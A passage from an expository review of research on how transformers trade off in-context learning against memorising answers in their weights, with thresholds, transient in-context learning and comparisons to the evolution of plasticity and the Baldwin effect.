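The formula implies that the threshold grows as $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$, so doubling the length of the prompt should raise the threshold by a factor of 2.7. Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the original transformer. This comparison is a demanding test of the formula because they had measured the memorising exponent in networks that never saw a prompt.

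All three kinds of sudden emergence occur in this experiment. The strategy a network ends up with changes at a threshold number of items. In runs that learn to copy, accuracy on new items jumps from chance to nearly perfect. Near the threshold, runs with identical settings can have different outcomes, because the time to learn copying depends exponentially on the initial matching strength. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks on 9,666 items, and most either learned to copy fairly early or still had not after 450,000 steps. Averaging over such runs would hide this split, and may have done so in Chalmers's experiment.

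Small details of the data can affect the outcome. When labels are random, one of them is usually a little more common in the prompt, and the unlabelled item is slightly more likely to have that label. Predicting the more common label helps the copying part start to learn. When Nguyen and Reddy put exactly 50 of each label in every prompt, many more runs failed to learn copying and the threshold rose greatly. Reddy's earlier network depended on a similar intermediate step, in which it picked one of the prompt's labels at random.

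The memorising part could eventually learn every set that Nguyen and Reddy tried, from 500 to 50,000 items, so a lack of capacity did not cause this threshold. They point out that if a few items are common and a great many are rare, as in Chan and colleagues' skewed distribution, the memorising part may never fully learn the rare ones. The remaining error would then let copying develop eventually.

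### A trade-off between accuracy and complexity

In the race, the strategy that forms early can block the other. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, instead treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence. Memorising predicts the training data better, but it is more complex, because it requires a record of every task. The log odds in favour of memorising are

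$$\ln\frac{P_M}{P_G} = \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}(L_G - L_M) - \ln 2\,\left(C_M^{\beta} - C_G^{\beta}\right)$$

where $M$ is the memorising strategy, $G$ the general one and $n$ the number of training steps. $L$ is a strategy's average error on the training tasks, and $C$ is its complexity. Ideally, $C$ would be the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy. Nobody can compute this in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each strategy and used the size of the resulting file. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behaviour of trained networks. The predicted output is an average of the two strategies' outputs, weighted by $P_M$ and $P_G$.

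Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, $\alpha$ is 0.5, the difference in error is 0.1 and the whole complexity term is 10. After 6,400 steps, the log odds of memorising are $80 \times 0.1 - 10 = -2$, which gives it a weight of 12 percent. The two strategies have equal weight after 10,000 steps, and memorising has a weight of 88 percent after 14,400. More tasks raise the complexity term and usually bring the two strategies' errors closer together. If doubling the tasks raised the complexity term to 15 and reduced the difference in error to 0.08, the strategies would not have equal weight until about 35,000 steps.

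Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, labelling items and predicting draws from urns of coloured balls. They fitted its three parameters to 80 percent of the combinations of number of tasks and training time, and the formula also predicted the networks' outputs for the rest. The correlation between the predicted weight of memorising and the networks' measured position between the two strategies was at least 0.98 in each kind of task. The measure of complexity is less secure, because in three labelling conditions it gave poor predictions until they multiplied the code size of the general strategy by five.

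The formula produces a threshold in the number of tasks, because the balance between the two strategies changes quickly near equal odds, but it doesn't produce a jump when the general strategy first appears. It applies only after an early stage of training, once the network's behaviour resembles a mixture of the two strategies, and from then on it describes a shift along an S-shaped curve. It also doesn't specify how gradient descent would weigh the two strategies, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's equations track the strength of particular parts of the network.

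### Two thresholds, model size and training length

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) found evidence for a race at some numbers of tasks and for a limit on memory at others. The sequences consisted of ten symbols, and each task was a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. A two-layer transformer could predict the next symbol either by recognising the table and recalling it, or by using an induction head to count what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence.

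The network memorised when trained on fewer than about 94 tables. With more, it abruptly formed an induction head, and the number of tables did not affect how long this took. At 94 tables, some of the 64 runs with different seeds formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

Gibson and colleagues then changed how quickly the network learned each strategy. Slowing the first step of the induction head, without altering what the network could compute, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of the current table, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. These results are strong evidence that a race between the two strategies sets the lower threshold.

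They estimate that a second threshold lies at about 7,000 tables. Between the two, the network first learns the general method but eventually memorises. Above 7,000, it should keep the general method however long it trains. No run can show this directly, so Gibson and colleagues extrapolated from the time that memorising took to overtake the general method, which grew as

$$\Delta t \propto (7000 - K)^{-2}$$

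where $K$ is the number of tables. Going from 3,500 to 5,250 tables would therefore make the wait about four times as long. A separate extrapolation, from the share of tables that the network memorised, gave about 5,000. The likely cause is limited capacity. In a reduced model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised table into a prediction lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

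This helps explain the effect of model size. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold of only about 2,000 to 4,000 tasks in a smaller transformer. Making that model wider or deeper raised the threshold, though widening their main model had no effect. Wurgaft and colleagues also found more memorising in networks with wider layers. A larger model may therefore need more varied data to keep a general method, because it can store more tasks. Penalising large weights lowered Raventós and colleagues' threshold, but the networks also performed worse.

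The effect of training length is more disputed. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller model for four times as long, up to two million steps, and the threshold didn't move. Wurgaft and colleagues object that distance from ridge regression is not enough to judge by. In their experiments, networks that seemed to have passed the threshold kept getting closer to both ridge regression and memorising, but approached memorising faster. They expect many such networks would eventually memorise. However, their examples had 256 and 512 tasks, far fewer than the thresholds Raventós and colleagues reported, and may correspond to the range between Gibson and colleagues' two thresholds. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' own formula, the time before a network memorises can also become infinite if the two strategies make nearly the same predictions.

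### Natural-language tasks

Raventós and colleagues acknowledged that the tasks in ordinary text are hard to count, so these thresholds can't be applied directly to language models. Researchers can more easily vary how useful the examples in a prompt are. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) did so with four language models of 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained the models further on translation, on writing database queries and on converting requests in several languages into a formal representation, with solved examples in the prompts.

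Models trained with randomly chosen examples in their prompts gradually lost the ability to use examples. After such training on translation, a closely related example in the prompt hardly improved the result. These models used related examples less well than models trained without any examples. Random examples seldom help with the sentence at hand, so training mostly improves what the weights store.

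Choosing only similar examples made the translation models learn less of the task in their weights, do worse when the prompt contained nothing closely related, and become more prone to copy from irrelevant examples. Malu and colleagues got the most consistent results by mixing three kinds of prompts: those with random examples, those with similar examples, and those with one similar example among random ones. Chan and colleagues' bursty prompts had a comparable effect in small networks because they also made the context useful for the answer.

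The models in these experiments could already learn from prompts before the extra training, and Malu and colleagues did not vary the number of tasks. Their results therefore concern which data preserve in-context learning in language models, and do not show how many tasks are needed to produce it.

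## In-context learning that fades with further training

When the number of tasks falls between Gibson and colleagues' two thresholds, a network first learns the general method and later memorises. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already observed such a change in networks that label pictures, even though these networks could have solved the training task by copying from the prompt. The change would parallel the Baldwin effect only if learning from the prompt helped the network memorise answers later.

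### A peak and a slow decline

Singh and colleagues reused the handwritten characters and 12-layer transformer that Stephanie Chan and colleagues used in 2022. All training prompts were bursty and all labels stayed fixed, so the model could succeed either by copying the label from the prompt or by memorising it.

They also kept the 2022 test of in-weights learning, in which the prompt contains no answer to copy. To measure in-context learning, they showed the model four drawings of each of two characters, with one character randomly labelled 0 and the other 1, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

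The 2022 experiments stopped after 500,000 training steps, before in-context learning peaked. Singh and colleagues continued most runs for 50 million steps and found that in-context learning slowly declined after its peak, while in-weights learning improved and the training error kept falling. Someone tracking only the training error would therefore not notice the decline.

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect, but other changes did:

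| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings of each character | Higher | Faster |
| Moderately unequal character frequencies | Much later | Slow |
| Extremely unequal frequencies | None, because it never emerges | None |
| Wider network | Higher | Slower |
| Moderate penalty on large weights | Similar emergence | Little or none during the run |

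With the penalty on large weights, in-weights learning faded instead of in-context learning, which suggests that copying from the prompt needs smaller weights than memorising does. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded.

Extra width probably protects in-context learning by reducing its competition with memorising for space in the network. Wider networks consistently memorised better when the training data permitted only memorising, but they did not consistently learn in context better when the data permitted only in-context learning. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) reproduced the rise and decline of in-context learning with four seeds in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. Networks that grew from 4 to 12 layers during training, or applied the same four layers three times, retained more in-context learning than an ordinary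 12-layer network but memorised less.

### The hybrid that takes over

In the 2023 experiments, the networks labelled their training prompts perfectly but improved only very slowly on the test of in-weights learning. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found an explanation for this in a smaller transformer with two attention layers. Each prompt contained two labelled characters from a set of 12,800, and one of the two matched the character to be labelled.

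The network ended up with a hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). It has memorised which label belongs to each character, but it can produce that label only if the label appears somewhere in the prompt. If a character's label is 24, the network copies 24 from the prompt, even if the prompt attaches it to a different character. The trained network was right 98.7 percent of the time when the correct label was present but attached to the wrong character, and 0.08 percent of the time when the label was absent.

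When the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt, the network followed the prompt early in training and its memory later, with both strategies present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. The replacement was gradual and incomplete, because the network still needed the prompt to supply the label. Training prompts always supplied it, so this dependence did not hurt performance during training. Similarly, the question marks that remain in Hinton and Nowlan's populations barely reduce the fitness of the individuals that carry them.

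### Parts that both strategies use

In-context learning in this network relies on a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second. Singh and colleagues found that CIWL uses the same second-layer heads to find a label and copy it, but the first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads therefore find a label by its identity rather than by the character before it.

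Swapping weights between saved copies of the network confirmed this. When the researchers gave earlier copies the second layer from the end of training, the copies behaved almost as before, except during the initial plateau. Freezing the first layer at any point stopped the change of strategy.

The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning emerges at all. On data with shuffled labels, which only in-context learning can solve, the network remained on a long plateau. It learned quickly when its second layer and output weights were taken from a finished CIWL network and held fixed. That finished network had gone through a phase of in-context learning, which might have shaped those weights, so Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that only CIWL could solve. Its weights also made in-context learning possible, but only if taken after about 10 million to 32 million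 training sequences. Earlier weights had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialised.

In-context learning still appeared for a while when the researchers switched this second network to ordinary training prompts early on, but not when they switched it after CIWL had fully formed. CIWL thus helps in-context learning to emerge while CIWL is slowly developing, but prevents it once fully formed. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

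### A minimal mathematical model

They reproduced this pattern with four vectors that gradient descent adjusts to reduce the loss

$$\left(\|a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\right)\|d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\alpha\|a\otimes d\|^2$$

The starred vectors are the correct values, and $\otimes$ multiplies every element of one vector by every element of the next. In-context learning needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while CIWL needs $d$, $b$ and $c$, where $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$, because the first layer can't fully support both strategies. A positive $\mu$ leaves some error even when in-context learning is perfect.

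Suppose that $b$ and $c$ are already correct, that $a$ and $d$ are single numbers whose correct value is 1, and that $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are both 0.1, as in the simulations. The loss becomes

$$\left((1-a)^2+0.1\right)(1-d)^2+0.1\,a^2d^2$$

| State | $a$ | $d$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| In-context learning only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| In-context learning and half-formed CIWL | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
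| CIWL only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the full simulations, $d$ has 160 elements and the other vectors have 20 each, so $d$ is slower to learn and in-context learning emerges first. Increasing $d$ still reduces the remaining error, and as $d$ grows, the competition term pushes $a$ back towards zero.

If $\mu$ is zero, in-context learning alone removes all the error, and the model stays at that solution. Singh and colleagues therefore tried making matching easier. The prompt normally contains a different drawing of the character to be labelled, but they used exactly the same drawing, and in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in the larger 12-layer network. The model assumes the advantage of CIWL through the choice of $\mu$ rather than deriving it, but the experiment supports the researchers' view that imperfect matching causes that advantage.

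### Does in-context learning speed the storing of answers?

Even if in-context learning comes first, there is a Baldwin effect only if it makes the network store answers sooner, or store answers that the network would not otherwise find.

The order itself is well established in these tasks. It also occurs in the regression tasks of Raventós and colleagues, where Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, observed networks that first behaved like ridge regression and then specialised in their training tasks. It is not universal, however. In a two-layer transformer that Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, stored associations formed first. They then reduced the average gradient for in-context learning to a fraction

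$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its previous size, where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token's usual association is wrong. If both are 10 percent, only 19 percent of the gradient remains.

One strategy can also precede another without helping it. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, which combines fixed features and cannot build circuits. On the regression tasks, it learns simple components of the memorising solution first and complicated ones with more data. The simple components alone happen to approximate the general method, so performance on new tasks improves and later gets worse. The kernel determines this order, so the general method need not speed up the learning that follows.

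Singh and colleagues' weight swaps are strong evidence that the two strategies share parts, at least in their small network. But fading does not require a shared induction head. Wurgaft and colleagues observed the same kind of decline in a one-layer transformer that predicts draws from urns and never forms an induction head.

The evidence that in-context learning speeds up storage is much weaker. In the most direct test, Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token. In-context learning never emerged, but CIWL developed on much the same schedule. A one-layer network, which showed no in-context learning, also learned CIWL as well as the two-layer one. In this task, then, the later strategy helps the earlier one, the reverse of what Baldwin proposed. The first test blocked in-context learning but left the shared second layer free to develop, so it doesn't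 rule out that early development of that layer helps CIWL.

The minimal model suggests why the net effect could be small. In-context learning helps to build $b$ and $c$, which CIWL also needs. But when $b$ and $c$ are already correct and $a$ rises from 0 to 1, the error signal that builds $d$ falls by a factor of 11, from 1.1 to 0.1 of its unscaled size. This is Mayley's hiding effect in a network, because storing the right answer brings little further improvement once the prompt nearly provides it.

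Training can be arranged so that reading rules from the prompt speeds up storing them in the weights. In *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) taught a language model with 3 billion weights to translate strings of characters in five steps, each with its own phrasebook of rules. They first trained it on many phrasebooks, so that it could translate with the rules in its prompt. Then they trained it on one new set of phrasebooks, with some of the rules randomly missing from each prompt. The model learned to translate without any rules in the prompt, and it needed about a tenth as many examples as a model with the same preparation whose prompts never contained the new rules.

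Omitting rules from the prompts was essential, because when the prompts always contained every rule the model needed, it did not learn to translate without them. It stored only rules whose absence increased its training error, much as genes replace learning only if having to learn reduces fitness. Zhu and colleagues also found that an unprepared model failed, but that model lacked the translation procedure as well as the ability to use the phrasebooks. Their experiment shows that in-context learning can help a network store information under a deliberately designed curriculum, but not that this happens when in-context learning emerges and fades by itself.

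### When stored answers become more accurate

A different theory explains fading without shared circuits. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, analysed a model that contains a memorising predictor $g$ and a prompt-based predictor $h$, and learns how much to trust each:

$$f=\alpha g+(1-\alpha)h$$

Here $\alpha$ can differ between inputs. The memorising predictor has little data at first, but its excess error for an input that it has seen $N$ times shrinks roughly as

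$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The prompt-based predictor can be useful much earlier, but irrelevant examples in the prompt leave it with some error. Given enough data, memorising wins wherever its own lowest possible error is smaller.

In-context learning should fade at different times for common and rare classes. In one experiment, five common classes made up 90 percent of the data and five rare ones the other 10 percent. If memorising became better than in-context learning once the network had seen a class 600 times, the switch would come after about 3,300 training examples for a common class and 30,000 for a rare one. Bryan Chan and colleagues found that transformers lost in-context learning sooner for common classes, so for a while a single network used both strategies. With enough noise in the inputs, memorising remained difficult and in-context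 learning did not fade.

Label noise can favour either memorising or copying from the prompt. Suppose each label is independently wrong with probability $p$. Memorising the usual label gives an error rate of $p$, while copying a single label from the prompt gives $2p(1-p)$. At 10 percent noise, the error rates are 10 and 18 percent. But if the label in the prompt and the label used for scoring always share the same mistake, copying makes no errors.

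The theory does not predict what happens when both strategies can work perfectly, as in Singh and colleagues' task. In such cases, Bryan Chan and colleagues found that in-context learning weakened but did not completely disappear with handwritten characters, and persisted with artificial data.

### Resetting the embeddings

If fading depends on the network having time to store answers, regularly erasing those answers should prevent it. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Dual Process Learning*. They studied whether a network could rely on context alone to use a token whose embedding, the list of weights that represents it, was random.

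In one task, a small transformer had to work out whether a word was a noun or an adjective before completing a pattern. It could infer this from the word's position or memorise it. With ordinary training, its ability to handle random embeddings appeared early and then vanished, even when it still used context for familiar words. When Anand and colleagues reset all embeddings every 1,000 steps, the ability persisted, but the network could no longer memorise common words. When they reset the embeddings only during the first part of training, the network kept both strategies, using stored information for common words and context for rare or new ones. A penalty on large weights, which had helped in the 2023 experiments, did not preserve the ability to handle random embeddings.

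Resetting has the effect that Maynard Smith expected of a changing environment, because stored information goes out of date before the network can rely on it. Temporary resetting also works, which shows that a network can keep its general method after conditions become stable.

### Evidence from language models

Anand and colleagues also examined saved copies of BERT-style language models. They inserted random embeddings into sentences such as "The dog is happy" and tested whether the models' activations still distinguished the noun from the adjective. Accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. They saw a similar decline in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token. These results show that one kind of context use can fade in language models, but they cover only the handling of unfamiliar tokens, not the ability to learn a task from examples.

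Bryan Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a model with 1.8 billion weights, to memorise which cities eight people live in. They then stated in the prompt that each person lived in an invented city, Kjheergg. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, and the fine-tuned model did so four times. Its other answers were two memorised cities and two garbled names. Memorising can override the prompt in a language model, but fine-tuning on eight facts is very different from long pretraining.

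*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can also make models perform worse after fine-tuning. That decline does not show whether the models had lost in-context learning.

Checkpoints of larger models show a use of context that improves late in pretraining. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models invented word endings for "big", "small", "one" and "many", showed three of the four combinations, and asked for the fourth. Copying the most similar example gives the wrong answer. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, OLMo-2-7B began to rely more on the requested meaning than on that example. Its accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the missing form unaided at about 3.6 trillion. Four of 16 other model series ended above the accuracy criterion.

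The endings changed in every prompt, so the models had no stored answers that could displace in-context learning. Singh and colleagues suggested that the huge number of rare words in natural language may delay fading. Testing this would require saving copies of a model throughout pretraining and giving them prompts like those in the Gemini experiment, which contradict facts the model has had time to memorise.

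## A direct test of the evolutionary predictions in transformers

In most of the experiments where in-context learning faded, the labels stayed fixed throughout training and the prompts gave them correctly. Biologists treat both conditions as variables. They expect plasticity to evolve when the environment keeps changing and cues reliably indicate how to respond, and fixed traits to evolve when the environment is stable, the cues are poor or plasticity itself lowers fitness. Ku and colleagues tested whether the same conditions determine if a transformer relies on its prompt or its weights.

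### The predictions in biology

*Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) describes a consensus among theorists that the predictability and timescale of environmental change are crucial in determining when learning evolves. Direct tests are difficult because researchers rarely know what conditions a species faced in the past. Breeding experiments avoid this problem. In one, described in *Origins of Knowledge*, Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of fruit flies. The results supported the idea that a species learns best from the kinds of cue that were reliable during its evolution.

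*Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (Botero, Weissing and colleagues, 2015) simulated organisms with genes for insulation against heat and cold, including one that determined whether they adjusted their insulation to a cue about the coming temperature. This plasticity reduced their fitness somewhat, but it evolved where the temperature changed quickly and the cue was informative. If the temperature changed slowly and the cue was poor, the organisms ignored the cue, and their genes changed with the climate over generations. If change was both fast and unpredictable, they evolved insulation that suited the average temperature, or produced light or heavy insulation at random.

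Each response evolved in its own region of the settings, with little overlap. Botero and colleagues ran 100 simulations for every setting, and at most settings the outcomes were very consistent. The simulations therefore show thresholds in the task settings where the evolved response changes, but mostly no split between runs at the same setting.

### Changing tasks and unreliable prompts

Ku and colleagues trained small transformers with four layers on two tasks. In the regression task, each training step had its own sine wave:

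$$f_t(x) = A_t \sin(x + \phi_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the wave's amplitude and $\phi_t$ its phase. A prompt contained ten points from the wave and another input, for which the network had to predict the output. To make the prompt less reliable, the researchers added random noise to the ten points. To control stability, they mixed the previous wave's settings, $\theta_{t-1}$, with newly drawn ones, $\tilde\theta_t$:

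$$\theta_t = \alpha\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\tilde\theta_t$$

With $\alpha = 0$, every step has an unrelated wave. With $\alpha = 1$, the wave never changes.

The classification task used 1,623 handwritten characters, each labelled 0 or 1. Each prompt contained two labelled characters, one of which matched the character the network had to label. The network could copy the matching character's label from the prompt or recall the character's label from its weights. Each label in the prompt was correct with probability $\rho$, between 0.5 and 1. From one training step to the next, each character kept its true label with probability $\gamma$, giving a stability of $\alpha = 2\gamma - 1$. At a stability of 0.99, a label changes once every 200 steps on average.

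The researchers combined 11 levels of stability with 12 levels of reliability in each task, and separately tested nine values for the number of characters. They trained each of the resulting 273 configurations with three random seeds, for 819 runs in total. Each run lasted 50,000 steps of 128 prompts, or 6.4 million prompts.

### Measuring reliance on the prompt

To find out which strategy a network used, Ku and colleagues gave it prompts from a new task, unrelated to the current training task. They compared its answer with the one the prompt implied and with the one that was correct in the current training task. If $E_{ICL}$ is the error relative to the prompt's answer and $E_{IWL}$ the error relative to the training task's answer, the preference for in-context learning is

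$$S = \frac{E_{IWL}}{E_{ICL} + E_{IWL}}$$

Suppose the prompt's wave has a height of 0.8 at the new input, the training wave has a height of −0.4, and the network predicts 0.5. The squared errors are $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so the score is $0.81/0.90 = 0.9$. Ku and colleagues confirm in their conference slides that a score of 1 means pure reliance on context and 0 means pure reliance on weights. The paper's abstract reports that stable environments favour reliance on weights over ICL. One heading gives the reverse, but this is a slip, since the text below it agrees with the abstract.

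A score of 0.5 may come from a network that mixes the two strategies, or from one that has learned neither and gives each label a probability of 50 percent.

### What stability and reliability did

The main predictions held. In both tasks, the final preference for context fell steeply as the task approached complete stability. When the task varied, networks relied more on the prompt if its examples were reliable. In classification, reliability had the most influence on the final strategy when stability was below 0.95.

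Stability matters so little below that level because a stored label is useful only if it is still correct the next time the network has to label that character. By a rough calculation, that happens about once every 13 steps if all 1,623 characters are equally likely.

| Stability, $\alpha$ | Average steps between label changes | Chance that a label is the same after 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 63% |
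| 0.95 | 40 | 76% |
| 0.99 | 200 | 94% |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 99% |
| 1 | no changes | 100% |

If the prompt's labels are right 95 percent of the time, copying them is more accurate than recalling a label from 13 steps earlier when stability is below about 0.992. A real network needs more than one example to replace a stored label, so its crossover should be even closer to 1.

The table also shows that the steepness of the fall depends partly on the scale, because a small increase in stability, from 0.95 to 0.999, makes labels last 50 times as long. The evidence for a threshold is therefore weaker than in Lange and Sprekeler's bandit, where the formula itself predicts a switch from no exploration to several pulls.

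The training schedule may also have made the fall steeper. Ku and colleagues reduced the learning rate along a cosine curve. If it ended at zero, as is common, it was below 10 percent of its peak for the last 10,000 steps, so the networks could barely update their weights. At a stability of 0.999, a label from 10,000 steps earlier is no better than a guess. Only completely stable labels were certain to still be correct at the end of training.

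Regression has another complication, because the formula for $\alpha$ also changes how varied the waves are. Mixing each new wave with the previous one averages out their differences. Over many steps, the spread of amplitudes and phases settles at a fraction

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}}$$

of its original size, which is one third at a stability of 0.8. A network that ignores the prompt and always produces the best single wave then has a mean squared error of about 0.16, compared with 0.54 at a stability of 0. The more stable regression tasks were thus also less diverse, which by itself favours storing answers. The test waves still came from the full range, so a network trained on similar waves may also have scored lower because it handled unfamiliar ones badly. Classification is the cleaner test, since both labels remain equally common at every level of stability.

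### Which strategy comes first

With fully stable labels, the classification networks relied on the prompt early in training and gradually shifted to their weights. In regression at a stability of 0.8, by contrast, the networks first approximated the waves from their weights and developed a strong preference for context only later, particularly when the examples had little noise.

*Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explained both orders with a relative-cost hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn, even if the other will eventually work better. To classify characters from its weights, the network has to memorise 1,623 labels, whereas copying requires only a way to match two pictures. In regression, storing one typical wave is easy, but working out a new one from ten points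 requires a more complicated procedure.

For the final version, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, the researchers added a measure of this cost, the prequential codelength. It adds up a network's errors as it learns:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x_t; \theta_{t-1})$$

Here $P(y_t \mid x_t; \theta_{t-1})$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct answer before it trains on that example. Guessing between two labels adds 0.69 to the codelength per example. A network that guesses for 1,000 examples and then makes no errors has a codelength of about 690, and one that guesses for 10,000 examples has a codelength of about 6,900. For regression, Ku and colleagues summed squared errors instead.

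The researchers measured the cost of each strategy in a setting that strongly favoured it. For in-context learning, the task changed completely at every step and the prompts were perfectly reliable. For in-weights learning, the task never changed and the prompts were as unreliable as the experiment allowed. In-context learning had the lower cost in classification, and in-weights learning had the lower cost in regression. In both cases, the strategy with the lower cost was the one that appeared first.

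Codelength mostly reflects how quickly a network learns one strategy when the other is of little use. The hypothesis therefore predicts that the strategy learned faster under those conditions will also be learned first when both are useful. This prediction could have failed, because the two strategies may share parts, as Singh and colleagues found, and learning one may then speed up or delay learning the other. The prediction held in two tasks, which is limited evidence.

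The hypothesis also fits a result from Musat and colleagues, who saw stored associations form before in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. Most of the learning in that network happened along four directions in the weights. In-context learning needed three of them and in-weights learning only one.

### Reversing the order

Ku and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by making memorisation easier. They kept stability at 0.999 and prompt reliability at 95 percent, and reduced the number of characters from 1,623 to as few as 100. If the characters are equally likely, it takes on average about 13,000 prompts, or roughly 100 training steps, to ask for each of the 1,623 characters at least once. With 100 characters, it takes only about 520 prompts, or roughly four steps.

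With 1,623 characters, the networks relied mainly on context from early in training onward. With 100, they first relied strongly on their weights, with a preference score below 0.2, and later switched to context. This is good evidence that the difficulty of memorising affects which strategy comes first, because the researchers varied that difficulty while keeping stability and reliability the same. It also fits Nguyen and Reddy's account of a race between memorising and copying.

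The later switch to context is harder to explain. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, a network that memorises everything has no error left from which to learn copying. Here some error remained, because labels occasionally changed. But stored labels should still have been the better choice in the long run, if the network could keep them up to date, because labels changed only once every 2,000 steps while the prompt was wrong 5 percent of the time.

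The stored labels lose this advantage if the network takes more than about 100 steps to correct a changed label, because more than 5 percent of its labels are then out of date. The falling learning rate would make these corrections steadily slower. This may explain why the networks eventually began relying on the prompt, but testing it would require repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate.

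### When the prompt is always right

In classification with perfectly reliable prompts, the networks still strongly preferred context at the end of training, even if the labels never changed. Ku and colleagues call this a deviation from biology, where the burden of maintaining plasticity should count against it in a stable environment. They suggest that maintaining in-context learning may place almost no burden on a transformer, or that memorising the labels may be too difficult.

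Mayley's hiding effect could also contribute, because perfect copying leaves no errors for stored labels to correct. If only 95 percent of prompts are reliable, copying fails in one prompt out of 20, and a network with stable labels stored in its weights can avoid those failures. Unreliable prompts therefore play the same role as the costs of learning in the Baldwin effect.

The runs may also have been too short to show a decline in in-context learning. Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer network, also with stable labels and reliable prompts, that still used both strategies until about 20 million training sequences. Ku and colleagues stopped after 6.4 million. The two timescales are not directly comparable because the networks and numbers of characters differed, but finding in-context learning at 6.4 million sequences does not show that it would last indefinitely.

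The contrast with biology is also less clear than it seems. De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, point out that decades of experiments have often found weak or no costs of plasticity. Their models show that a substantial cost could remain hidden if individuals with more resources are both more plastic and more successful for other reasons. Plasticity may then appear harmless or even beneficial.

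Plasticity can also disappear when maintaining it does not reduce fitness. *Phenotypic plasticity explains apparent reverse evolution of fat synthesis in parasitic wasps* describes simulated organisms with a genetic switch that turns fat production on or off according to the fat available in the environment. When the environment always provided plenty of fat, the organisms kept production off, but the switch soon stopped working properly because it accumulated mutations that did no harm while production stayed off. In a transformer that copies every label, by contrast, damage to the copying mechanism would immediately cause errors unless the model had also stored the labels.

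### How far the analogy reaches

Ku and colleagues describe their comparison as functional. Evolution and training both have to use information that remains valid for different lengths of time. The comparison explains why a strategy is useful in certain conditions, but not how gradient descent builds it. Their tasks are also much simpler than language, where some facts hold for centuries and others change from one document to the next, so a single value for stability would not describe the training data.

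The number of runs limits what the experiment can show about sudden emergence. Each published point is an average over three seeds, which can hide a split between strategies, as Chalmers's averages could. The error bars would reveal a split among the three, but three seeds can miss a less common outcome. If one run in five ended with a different strategy, there would be about an even chance that none of the three did.

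Simulations of evolution suggest such splits are possible. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulated the evolution of 1,000 organisms with small neural networks that predicted the quality of food. The organisms could spend part of their lives learning, but this left less time for eating. When the best food changed every generation, they evolved to spend about 17 of their 500 time steps on learning. When it changed only slightly, once every 100 generations, learning disappeared and the organisms adapted through genetic changes instead.

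These results match the predictions about stability, but at some intermediate settings repeated simulations had different outcomes. In one case with a lifespan of 50 steps, learning evolved in roughly half of the 40 populations. Kozielska and Weissing suspected that some populations had evolved networks that were less suited to learning, but they could not confirm this. A transformer's random starting weights might have a similar effect near the point where the two strategies are equally good, but three seeds per setting are too few to test this.

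The same averaging could hide jumps during training. Ku and colleagues relate the late arrival of in-context learning in regression to grokking, in which a network abruptly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Only individual training curves, with frequent measurements around the change, would show whether each network jumps.

The experiments also do not test for a Baldwin effect, because Ku and colleagues did not compare how quickly networks memorise labels with and without an earlier phase of copying.

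## What the cases share and where selection and gradient descent differ

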